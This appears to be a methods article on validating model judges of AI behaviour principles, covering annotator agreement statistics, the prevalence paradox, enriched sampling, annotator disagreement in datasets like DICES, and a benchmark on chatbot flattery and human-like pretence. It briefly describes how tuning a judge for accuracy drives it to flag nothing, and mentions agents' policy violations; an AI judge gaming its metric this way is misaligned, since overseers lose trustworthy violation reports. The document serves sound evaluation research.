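- AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two annotators' flag rates. With p at 0.05 this is 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

Positive agreement leaves out the replies that both annotators cleared. It is twice the number of joint flags divided by the two annotators' total flags, or 4/10 = 0.40. If annotator A flagged a reply, there was a 40% chance that annotator B had flagged it too. Negative agreement, the same measure for clean labels, is 184/190 = 0.97.

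On Landis and Koch's scale, a kappa of 0.37 is "fair" and a kappa of 0.93 would be "almost perfect". An evaluator could honestly report either number for the same 200 labels, depending on which agreement statistic they used.

### The prevalence paradox

Suppose the annotators still disagree on six replies, three in each direction, but now agree on flagging 47 and clearing 47. Each flags half the replies, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.50 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.88.

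| | Rare violations (2 joint flags, 92 joint clears) | Balanced (47 and 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| PABAK | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Positive agreement | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Negative agreement | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described this drop in kappa as a paradox in *High agreement but low Kappa*. They also described how kappa rises when labellers' flag rates diverge, but that effect is tiny here. If annotator A alone had flagged all six disputed replies, kappa would be 0.38 instead of 0.37.

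When violations are rare, statistically independent labels would agree by chance on 90.5 of every 100 replies. Real annotators can therefore exceed chance agreement by at most 9.5 replies, and six disagreements remove most of that margin. In the balanced set, they can exceed chance agreement by up to 50 replies.

Adding clean texts does not in itself lower kappa. If the annotators labeled 900 more replies and both cleared all of them, observed agreement would rise to 0.994 and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.40. As the number of replies cleared by both annotators grows, kappa approaches positive agreement. A low kappa on a rare violation therefore mostly reflects how few of the annotators' flags match.

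### The case for AC1 and PABAK

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) argues that kappa misestimates chance agreement when a label is very rare or very common. In his model, each labeller either knows the correct label or flips a fair coin. Two labellers can agree by chance only if at least one of them flips a coin, in which case their labels match half of the time.

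Nobody can observe which labels were coin flips, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labellers use the two labels. His estimate is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of texts they flag. It is 1 when they flag half of the texts and 0 when they flag none. For the 100 replies it is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19, and half of that is the 0.095 chance term in the AC1 calculation. This term cannot exceed 0.50, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) also notes, while kappa's chance term can approach 1.

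Gwet also derives how kappa changes when the labellers' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two annotators each have 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity and make their errors independently. They agree on 90.5% of texts at any prevalence, but his formulas give very different coefficients:

| Prevalence | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Share of one annotator's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
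| 10% | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 28% |

This is a good argument against using kappa to compare annotators who labelled different sets of texts. Someone who scored 0.25 on ordinary traffic may be as careful as someone who scored 0.81 on a balanced test. PABAK stays constant in the table only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. When they differ, agreement itself depends on prevalence, as Gwet acknowledges.

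The same gap appears in real clinical data. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, examines diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder by four pairs of raters. The pairs agreed on 88% to 100% of patients. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1s were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. The article favours AC1 partly because its values are closer to the percentage agreement.

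AC1 is also steadier than kappa. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which it often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. In the flattery example, changing a single label could raise kappa from 0.37 to 0.52 or lower it to 0.19, while AC1 would stay between 0.92 and 0.94. The drawback is that AC1 depends mostly on the items both annotators cleared, so it hardly changes when they gain a shared violation or lose one of their only two.

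In the broadest comparison in AC1's favour, *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, Silveira and Siqueira (2022) calculated a range of coefficients on all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with between 1 and 68 items. They recommend G, which has the same formula as PABAK, and rank AC1 just behind it. They found that kappa led to a different statistical decision from G in about 21% of the tables with 64 items, and they count the decisions based on kappa in those tables as mistakes.

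The number of tables adds less support than it seems to, because Silveira and Siqueira judged the other coefficients against G. They chose G partly because decisions based on it conflicted least with those based on the others, and partly because earlier theoretical work favoured it. But G rises and falls exactly with observed agreement, so ranking coefficients by their closeness to G favours those that correct least for the agreement two inattentive labellers would reach. Kappa was invented to make that correction.

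### The case for keeping kappa

Other statisticians accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. Moons and Vandervieren quote Kraemer and colleagues (2002), who say that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure in a very homogeneous population. On this view, kappa is low for the 100 replies because they hardly test whether the annotators can recognise flattery. The annotators flagged only eight replies between them and agreed on two.

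Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object to AC1 itself. AC1 compares observed agreement with 2p(1 − p), the probability that two labellers *disagree* if each independently flags a share p of texts. This expected disagreement shrinks as violations become rarer. If observed agreement stays the same while the labels become more lopsided, AC1 rises and kappa falls, as happened between the balanced and the rare sets of replies.

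Gwet reached the formula by another route, so the coincidence does not refute him. The more serious objection is that AC1 can be close to 1 when the two sets of labels have no association. The annotators' example makes this easy to check against three extreme cases:

| Labellers | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
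| Two labellers who each flag 5% at random (expected values) | 0.905 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Two labellers who each flag 5% but never the same reply | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Annotator A and a judge that never flags anything | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

When both labellers flag 5 of the 100 replies, AC1 cannot fall below 0.89. Their AC1 of 0.93 is only 40% of the way from that minimum to 1. Vach and Gerke give a similar example in which two raters each use the common label 90% of the time and disagree as often as those rates allow, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

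The problem with AC1 is Gwet's assumption that an unsure annotator picks a label by coin flip. An annotator who does not understand a flattery criterion is more likely to leave the answer at "no". Because those careless labels are mostly "no", AC1's formula treats nearly all of them as certain.

Gwet's illustration has the same weakness. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 118, all in the common category. For each of the other seven, only one rater chooses the rare category. Gwet expects such raters to have high reliability and treats their slightly negative Scott's pi as a paradox. His expectation is reasonable if the raters' job is to confirm the common category, but a value near zero describes their agreement better if their job is to find the rare one.

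He also proves that AC1 has less bias than kappa when a trait is very rare or very common. Vach and Gerke reply that he measures bias against a true value defined by his own model, so AC1 should be expected to come closest. They leave open whether AC1 could be useful with its own scale, but reject applying Landis and Koch's labels to it. The 2013 personality-disorder article did apply them, and agreement between one pair of raters went from "moderate" under kappa to "substantial" under AC1.

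Vach and Gerke have a stronger argument than Gwet when the aim is to test whether people can apply a criterion to rare violations. AC1 barely separates the two annotators from labellers who ignored the text, whereas kappa and positive agreement separate them clearly. But Gwet is right that a low kappa does not prove the annotators incompetent, since the careful annotators in his model have a kappa of 0.25 at 2% prevalence. Their labels are still poor evidence about any single reply, because only 28% of their flags are correct. Kappa describes the labels on one set of texts, so assessing the labellers' general ability requires a different test.

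### Agreement on what is absent

Evaluations of model judges already use the alternatives to kappa. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) asked two annotators to choose the better answer in each pair or call a tie. They reported PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa because of the prevalence paradox. On 100 pairs with only slight differences in quality, the annotators agreed 96% of the time and AC1 was 0.958, but there was only one pair in which both preferred the answer designed to be better. This supports the paper's claim that people rarely see a clear winner in these pairs, but it is almost no evidence that the annotators would recognise a winner if there were one.

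On another 100 pairs, where the answers differed more, the annotators agreed every time. They preferred the better answer in 91 pairs and declared nine ties. Kappa for those labels would be 1 despite the imbalance, because a rare label lowers kappa only when annotators disagree.

Whether raters should get credit for agreeing that there is no violation depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner compare people labeling an ambiguous drawing with engineers inspecting aircraft. People may disagree about whether the drawing shows a rabbit or a duck but agree that it shows no other animal. Adding more animals to the list would raise their agreement without making the rabbit and duck labels more reliable. Aircraft engineers also leave most boxes on a defect checklist empty, but an empty box there can mean that a careful inspection found no defect.

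Adding principles to a checklist can raise agreement if annotators rarely flag violations of them. Suppose an evaluator adds nine criteria to the flattery criterion, and neither annotator flags any reply on those nine. If the evaluator averages agreement and chance agreement across all ten criteria, observed agreement becomes 0.994, PABAK 0.988 and AC1 0.994. Kappa calculated from the same averages remains 0.37, because criteria that nobody flags do not affect it.

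Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main coefficient before seeing the results, and to report it with observed agreement and each label's prevalence. They also recommend inspecting positive and negative agreement for each label. For a single violation criterion, readers can calculate all of these figures from a published two-by-two table.

### The judge that never reports a violation

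In the table of extreme cases, the silent judge, which never finds a violation, agrees with annotator A 95% of the time, while annotator B agrees with A 94% of the time. The silent judge also has higher PABAK and AC1. On any of these three measures, it would pass a test that required a judge to agree with people as well as people agree with each other.

In an equivalent case among Silveira and Siqueira's test tables, one rater puts all 200 items into the same category and the other puts ten of them elsewhere. G is 0.90, AC1 is 0.947 and kappa is 0. Silveira and Siqueira count kappa's zero as a failure, but it is a fair result for a judge whose task is to find violations.

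Accuracy, which is a judge's observed agreement with the reference labels, is a weighted average:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At 2% prevalence, specificity has 49 times the weight of sensitivity in the accuracy figure. A judge that clears every text has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its accuracy is 98%. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds four in five violations, but its accuracy is only 89.8%. A developer who adjusted a judge's prompt to maximise accuracy would therefore push it towards flagging nothing. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks the two judges correctly, at 50% and 85%.

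Precision has the opposite weakness. It falls when a judge flags too freely, but it doesn't measure how many violations the judge misses. Zhao and colleagues gave judges a prompt that put correctness first and tested them on the 100 pairs with nine agreed ties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared 42 ties with a precision of 0.119, and DeepSeek V4-Flash declared 33 with a precision of 0.152. Each found five of the nine agreed ties. With equal numbers of ties and clear winners, Claude's precision would be about 0.58 at the same error rates, so much of the low figure comes from the rarity of ties. But Claude also declared ties too freely, doing so wrongly on 37 of the 91 pairs with a clear winner.

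### Oversampling suspected violations

A random sample of ordinary replies is an inefficient way to validate a judge. At 2% prevalence, 100 random replies contain two violations on average, and 13% of such samples contain none. The evaluator can find more through enriched sampling, which means first running a quick screen, such as a keyword search or a second model told to flag anything doubtful, and then labelling a larger share of the flagged texts than of the rest.

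In another invented example, 10,000 replies contain 200 violations, and a screen marks 1,000 replies as suspect. Annotators label half of the suspects and a tenth of the rest. Their labels serve as the reference for a separate judge:

| Group | Replies in population | Labelled | Weight | Violations found | Violations the judge caught | Judge's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 75 | 60 | 85 |
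| Not suspect | 9,000 | 900 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 45 |

The 1,400 labels include 80 violations, compared with about 28 expected in a random sample of the same size. The evaluator should shuffle the groups together before labelling, because annotators who know that a reply is suspect may look harder for problems.

To estimate results for all 10,000 replies, the evaluator multiplies each labelled reply by its weight, which is the size of its group divided by the number labelled from it. The violations come to 75 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 200. The judge's correct flags come to 60 × 2 + 3 × 10 = 150, and its false alarms to 85 × 2 + 45 × 10 = 620. Precision is therefore 150/770, or 19%. Calculating the measures from the weighted table gives quite different results from the raw counts:

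| | Suspect replies only | All labelled replies, unweighted | Reweighted to the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 15% | 5.7% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 79% | 75% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Precision | 41% | 33% | 19% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Violations are more common in the enriched sample than in ordinary traffic, so kappa is higher and one flag in three is correct instead of one in five. Kappa from the enriched sample is still useful evidence that the judge can tell violations from clean replies, if the evaluator also reports how common violations are in the sample.

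Screening also changes sensitivity and specificity, even though neither depends directly on prevalence. Clean replies that look suspicious enough to be selected are harder to clear than other clean replies, and violations that the screen misses may also be harder for the judge to spot. Both measures would stay the same on average only if the violations and the clean replies were each sampled at random. Choosing blatant flattery and dry factual answers would instead make the judge look better on both measures than it would on borderline praise.

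Reweighting works only if every reply had some chance of selection. If the annotators had labelled only the suspects, the sample would include none of the 50 violations that the screen missed, and no weighting could correct for that. Even when every reply can be selected, large weights make estimates unstable. If the judge had missed one more violation among the suspects, its estimated sensitivity would fall from 75% to 74%, but one more miss in the other group would reduce it to 70%. A confidence interval has to reflect this instability, so a bootstrap should resample replies within each group and keep their weights. Estimating the violation rate from the judge's labels also requires correcting for the judge's errors.

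### How many texts to label

The expected number of random texts needed to find a given number of violations is that number divided by the prevalence. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 50 true violations takes an average of 50 / 0.02 = 2,500 texts. The number of violations in a sample of 2,500 has a standard deviation of 7, so an evaluator who labels exactly that many texts has nearly an even chance of finding fewer than 50. Labeling about 3,100 texts gives a 95% chance of finding at least 50.

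Among the suspect replies, where prevalence is 15%, about 333 labels would yield 50 violations on average. The evaluator would also need to label replies from the other group to estimate how many violations the screen missed. At the rates in the example, where 1,400 labels yielded 80 violations, finding 50 violations across both groups would take about 875 labels, roughly a third of the number needed with a random sample.

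Fifty violations are a modest target, because they give only a rough estimate of a judge's sensitivity, the share of violations it catches. If a judge catches 40 of the 50 violations in a random sample, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. That rules out a judge that never flags a violation, but it doesn't distinguish a judge that misses one violation in three from one that misses one in eight.

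## Studies of people applying the same principles

Before recruiting annotators, an evaluator has to decide whether they should all apply one written reading of a principle or each use their own judgement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. A company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, because it wants every annotator to apply the policy whether or not they like it. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, which are like survey answers. Many datasets are labelled without a deliberate choice between the two, so their labels neither capture a clear range of opinion nor apply one rule consistently.

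To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guide | 93.7% | 0.78 |

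Chance agreement, calculated from the two columns of results, was between 0.67 and 0.71 in every group, so the prevalence paradox cannot explain the difference in kappa. Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for a personal opinion. They also disagreed about much the same posts as those who received no guidance, which suggests that they relied on their own views. The experiment tested only one guide on one kind of content, and high agreement doesn't show that the guide defined hate speech well.

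A checklist evaluation is meant to be prescriptive, since judges decide whether a text breaks a stated principle. But a one-line criterion such as "flatters more than a polite human would" is more like the short definition than the detailed guide.

### Running a labelling study

The evaluator starts by writing a guide that contains the criterion, its exceptions and rulings on borderline cases. For flattery, the guide might count praise of a user's talent as a violation if the user hasn't shown any work. *CompOrca* (2026) describes a project to label whether answers in a training dataset comply with the requests, many of which have no possible answer. Under the project's guide, "cannot be answered" counts as compliant only if the request listed it as an option. One could argue for a more lenient rule, but with this one the annotators don't have to decide the question separately for each answer.

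Next, a few annotators label a small pilot sample and discuss every disagreement. The evaluator then revises the guide and trains the annotators on worked examples, as Glaese and colleagues did for Sparrow.

In the main study, at least two annotators label each text independently, without seeing the judge's label or the generator's name, because either could influence them. In Sparrow's usual procedure, the participant who had just tried to make the model break a rule also recorded whether it had, and so had a reason to believe the attempt had succeeded. The two independent raters in Glaese and colleagues' comparison of specific and general rules did not have this incentive. Their alpha on the merged specific rules was 0.53, only somewhat higher than the 0.44 for raters choosing the best of three replies, which is a different task.

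Agreement also varied between Sparrow's rules and was low for subtle ones, such as the rule against microaggressions. All the raters lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had a degree, and 81% were white. Even if these raters had agreed more, people targeted by microaggressions might have labelled the dialogues differently.

Annotators should also record which part of the guide they applied to each text, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends. Otherwise matching labels can hide different interpretations. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers gave different explanations even when their scores were unanimous.

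Evaluators should calculate agreement before the annotators discuss their labels, because discussion removes the disagreements the statistic is meant to measure. For *CompOrca*, the researchers labelled 450 answers without seeing the judge's votes, and a second annotator independently relabelled 150 of them. The two sets of labels matched on 96.7% of those 150, with a kappa of 0.933 (95% interval 0.867 to 0.987). The full sample contained 209 compliant and 241 non-compliant answers, so neither label was rare enough to depress kappa. But the researchers knew the project well, so newcomers using the same guide might do worse.

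*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports a harder case, in which two annotators checked 30 runs of AI agents on a benchmark called ClawsBench for policy violations. Before discussion they agreed on 27 runs, with a kappa of 0.52. Given that violations were rare, these figures fit only one split of the labels, in which both annotators flagged the same two runs, one flagged two more, and the other flagged one different run. After discussion, the final labels included five violations. Unless the annotators reversed an agreed label, they decided that all three disputed runs were violations. Each annotator had therefore missed at least one violation, and neither had raised a false alarm. Counting a run as a violation if either annotator flagged it would have produced the same labels without discussion, although 30 runs are too few to recommend that rule generally.

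Low agreement is harder to interpret in *SpecEval* (2025). Three paid annotators judged whether each model response complied with a statement from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The kappas between annotators were low, which the paper attributes to most responses being compliant. This is plausible, but positive agreement would show whether the annotators also flagged different responses.

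After the evaluator measures agreement, an adjudicator or the annotators together settle the disputed texts. If the evaluator then changes the guide to resolve these disputes, the annotators need to label a fresh sample, because agreement on the old one would no longer be a fair test.

### Criteria that change during labelling

People often cannot state their criteria fully until they have read some of the texts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine developers to write automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. The developers used EvalGen, a tool that let them choose criteria and grade outputs as good or bad. Five of the nine both wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of failure and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call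 this criteria drift.

Two developers began with a criterion that every extracted entity should be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model failed, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Suppose that a model produces 100 outputs with three entities each, and that 30 outputs contain one entity that is not a proper noun and 5 contain two or three. The violation rate is 35% if every entity must be a proper noun and 5% if most must be. A developer who graded one model before changing the criterion and another afterwards could mistake the effect of the change for a difference between the models.

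Keeping the original criterion also has a drawback, because labels can stay consistent without measuring what the developer wants to measure. One developer twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite no longer thinking the output was bad.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle criteria completely before judging outputs. They also argue that more time would not have ended the drift, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, since the developers had at most 40 minutes with the tool. The developers were also deciding what they wanted, whereas an annotator who applies somebody else's guide has less freedom to change the criteria. Such an annotator will still meet texts that the guide's writer did not foresee.

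This is a good reason to let criteria change during the pilot and fix them before the main study. One developer wanted EvalGen to make everyone read at least 20 outputs before choosing criteria. The criteria may still change later, particularly when a new model fails in a new way. An evaluator who then revises the guide has to relabel the older models' replies before comparing violation rates across releases.

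Newer tools build on the same idea. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a system that compares several attempts at a task and uses their differences to test and repair the criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a system that helps people derive scoring criteria from the outputs. Both systems suit the pilot stage, because using them on the replies in the main study would fit the criteria to the texts they are supposed to test.

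### Why annotators disagree

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe three causes of disagreement between annotators: operational failure, where an annotator misreads the task; policy ambiguity, where the guide is unclear; and value pluralism, where annotators understand the guide but differ about what is acceptable. Better training can reduce mistakes and clearer wording can resolve ambiguity, but differences in values require a decision about whose view should count.

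Oesterling and colleagues looked for all three in DICES, a dataset designed to preserve disagreement (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). One part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages and of racial and ethnic groups. Every rater answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering implausibly fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most labelling projects.

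A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of the safety questions. Just over 60% of the 36,400 ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

To explain the labels, Oesterling and colleagues first had a language model mark which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as "user: asks for advice". For each rater, a program then learned short rules that predicted an unsafe label from combinations of these concepts. The researchers compared each rater's rules with rules learned from expert labels. In earlier tests, mostly on labels from language models, such rules had predicted 71% to 91% of labels correctly.

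The comparison revealed examples of rater mistakes and of unclear wording in the policy. Some raters had marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot responded to a harmful statement by changing the subject instead of challenging it, or by asking a friendly follow-up question. The experts considered these replies safe, but the policy did not clearly settle either case.

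Comparisons between groups of raters suggested that their values differed. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to label the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age caused the difference. With only 350 conversations and many possible comparisons between groups, some patterns may be due to chance.

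The causes overlap. The policy does not cover whether a chatbot should correct a flat-earther, and filling that gap requires a value judgement. Oesterling and colleagues give the dataset's size as 43,050 ratings, which includes those of the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, so some apparent misunderstandings may be careless work.

Annotators can also disregard a clear guide. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), four annotators labelled each of 392 conversations and had a detailed written policy to consult. The policy listed piracy as a violation, yet three of the four did not flag a request for a way to download a copyrighted film for free. The paper counts about 100 similar cases and suggests that the annotators relied on a feeling that piracy is not really a crime. If so, what looks like a mistake came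 from their values, and rewriting a rule that was already explicit would probably not have helped much.

### Combining several labels

The most common way to turn several labels into one is a majority vote. Suppose three annotators are each right on 85% of texts and make their errors independently. The probability that all three are right is 0.85³ = 0.614. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.325. The majority is therefore right on 93.9% of texts.

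This gain shrinks if annotators share a misreading, because their errors are then no longer independent. Suppose all three misread the same 10% of texts but each is still right on 85% overall. Each must then be right on 94.4% of the remaining texts. If their errors on those texts are independent, the majority is right on 99.1% of them, which is 0.9 × 99.1%, or 89.2%, of the whole set. If every error is shared, the majority is no more accurate than one annotator.

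| Errors | Each annotator's accuracy | Agreement between two annotators | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 85% | 74.5% | 93.9% |
| Shared on 10% of texts, independent elsewhere | 85% | 90.6% | 89.2% |
| All shared | 85% | 100% | 85% |

As annotators share more of their errors, they agree more often and their majority vote becomes less accurate. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from agreement alone whether a majority vote has removed the annotators' errors. Annotators from similar backgrounds who learned from the same unclear guide are especially likely to share misreadings.

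Even if annotators' errors are independent, a majority vote may not be accurate enough when violations are rare. If the three annotators are each as accurate on violations as on clean texts, and 2% of texts are violations, only 24% of the majority's flags are correct, compared with 10% of a single annotator's.

Expert adjudication can correct a misreading that the annotators share. Aroyo and colleagues had one safety expert label each of the 350 conversations and a pool of five experts verify the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. Using the expert labels instead of the crowd's majority as the reference would therefore raise the violation rate by 26 percentage points.

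The experts also defined the raters' guidelines, so their labels are good evidence of what the policy was meant to cover but weaker evidence of what users would find unsafe. Checking an existing label is also less independent than labelling from scratch, because the first expert's answer may influence the others. The large gap between the experts and the crowd remains hard to explain. Oesterling and colleagues looked for reasons that led individual raters, but not the experts, to flag a reply, but most of the gap consists of replies that only the experts considered unsafe.

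A third method gives more weight to reliable annotators. Shankar and colleagues suggest that evaluation tools could estimate each grader's accuracy and correct for it. The standard way to do this is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assigns each annotator a sensitivity and a specificity, and each text a probability of being a violation. A program starts with the majority labels, uses them to estimate the annotators' error rates, uses those rates to update the probabilities, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stabilize.

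For example, suppose the model estimates that 20% of texts are violations. Annotator A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. If only A flags a text, the odds that it is a violation are:

(0.20 / 0.80) × (0.90 / 0.03) × (0.40 / 0.90)² = 1.48

This is a probability of 60%, so the model gives the same label as A, against the majority. If B and C flag a text and A does not, the probability is 48%, and the model again gives the same label as A.

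For yes-or-no labels, the model needs at least three annotators. Two annotators produce a table with three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the prevalence and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity. The basic model also assumes that annotators make independent errors on texts with the same true label. If two of three annotators misread the guide in the same way, their agreement can make them seem reliable, and the third, who read it correctly, may be given less weight.

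The evaluator can also keep the full distribution of labels. In DICES, a reply that 50 of 104 raters flagged and a reply that nobody flagged both count as safe under a majority vote, but the distribution shows the difference. Majorities from small panels are also unstable. If 40% of a large population would flag a reply, most members of a random panel of three would flag it 35% of the time.

Estimating the distribution of labels takes many raters. If a third of 104 raters flag a reply, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With three raters, the share who flag it can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative distribution requires dozens or hundreds of annotators for each text, and cite a study that collected labels from 641 people but covered only 15 texts. For most checklist evaluations, that many annotators would be affordable only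 for a small subset of the texts.

### Whether to use a single reference label

A single label suits a rule whose meaning somebody has the authority to decide. If a developer forbids financial advice, its written rule determines what counts as advice, and an annotator who thinks the rule too strict should still apply it. A public guide also lets outsiders see and criticise the rule. Disagreement between annotators then shows the evaluator where they have made errors or where the guide needs work. Calculating a judge's sensitivity and specificity in the usual way also requires a single label.

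Röttger and colleagues also note that reducing descriptive labels to one answer hides informative disagreement and can discard minority beliefs. Prescriptive labelling can exclude people who hold those beliefs earlier, if they have no part in writing the guide. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority passed. They suggest adding the under-represented groups' rules to a model of the majority's judgements. Those rules can only make a reply count as unsafe, so a group could add violations but could not reverse a majority judgement it considered too strict.

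The objections are most persuasive when a principle refers to people's reactions, as the principle against flattery does. An evaluator can write a guide that settles how to label the lighthouse reply, but the label will reflect the evaluator's own standard of politeness. The share of people who find the praise excessive is closer to what the principle refers to. But a developer comparing two models may need a fixed standard, and the guide is a reasonable way to supply one.

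Publishing the individual labels lets other researchers apply a different standard without repeating the study. Suppose three annotators label 1,000 replies. All three flag 40 of them, exactly two flag another 50, and only one flags another 110. The violation rate is 4% if a violation requires all three flags, 9% under a majority vote, and 20% if one flag is enough.

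## Studies comparing model judges with human labels

An evaluator can have a model judge label texts that people have already labelled, and count how often its labels match theirs. Most studies also report how often people agree with each other, and treat the judge as validated if the two figures are close.

### The EUDAIMONIA design code and its first test

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark on the Social AI Design Code, which has three principles. A chatbot should be open about not being human, protect people's relationships with each other, and not keep users talking longer than is useful to them. The code came from published research, listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists, and discussions with trust-and-safety staff at AI companies. Attorneys involved in court cases over harm to young chatbot users also contributed. Some requirements follow research on human relationships,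 which links liking and attachment to self-disclosure, returned affection, agreement and flattery. An informed adult can override any requirement, for instance by asking for role play.

The benchmark tests nine requirements that a labeller can check in a single reply:

- Openness: no slang or fake hesitation meant to seem human, no "we humans", and no silence about being an AI when a user treats the chatbot as a person.
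- Relationships: no invented life story, no claims to emotions, no deference to mistaken users, no flattery, and no posing as a substitute for human company.
- Usefulness: no engagement hooks, such as cliffhangers or invitations to come back.

A tenth requirement, against suggesting new communication channels unasked, dropped out because a search of real conversations found no violations.

Huang and colleagues' first comparison with people used 90 replies, each matched with one requirement. Six members of their research group worked in three pairs, and each pair labelled 30 replies. The benchmark's main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled all 90.

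| Annotators | Agreement with each other (kappa) | Judge's agreement with each |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 86.7% (0.70) | 90.0% and 76.7% |
| A3 and A4 | 96.7% (0.93) | 93.3% and 90.0% |
| A5 and A6 | 83.3% (0.63) | 86.7% and 83.3% |
| All | 88.9% (0.76) | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The judge's agreement was 2.2 percentage points lower, but 90 replies are too few to measure such a small gap. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 5 points in the judge's favour to 9 points against it.

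The same figures imply that the judge contradicted both annotators on seven of the 80 replies to which they gave the same label, or about 9%. The annotators gave different yes-or-no labels to another 10 replies, so the judge had to disagree with one of them each time. This accounts for 10 of its 24 disagreements, and the other 14 came from the seven replies on which it disagreed with both. A judge that matched all 80 shared labels would still have agreed with individual annotators only 94.4% of the time.

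These annotators and this judge had unusually good conditions for agreement, because the annotators were the researchers' colleagues and the researchers had tuned the criteria to this judge. Outside annotators given only the written criteria might agree less with the judge and with each other.

### Agreement on each requirement

Some requirements had only a few of the 90 replies, so Huang and colleagues ran another study with 180 new replies, 20 for each requirement. Two people again labelled every reply. The researchers compared the human labels with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and two judges from other companies, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three judges received the same criteria. The table gives percentage agreement, with kappa in brackets, starting with the requirements on which Claude did best relative to people.

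| Requirement | Two people | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slang or fake hesitation | 75% (0.47) | 82.5% (0.62) | 82.5% (0.65) | 62.5% (0.30) |
| Claims to emotions | 85% (0.68) | 77.5% (0.56) | 92.5% (0.84) | 77.5% (0.53) |
| Invented personal details | 95% (0.90) | 87.5% (0.75) | 97.5% (0.95) | 92.5% (0.85) |
| Disclosing AI identity | 80% (0.59) | 85% (0.68) | 80% (0.59) | 60% (0.29) |
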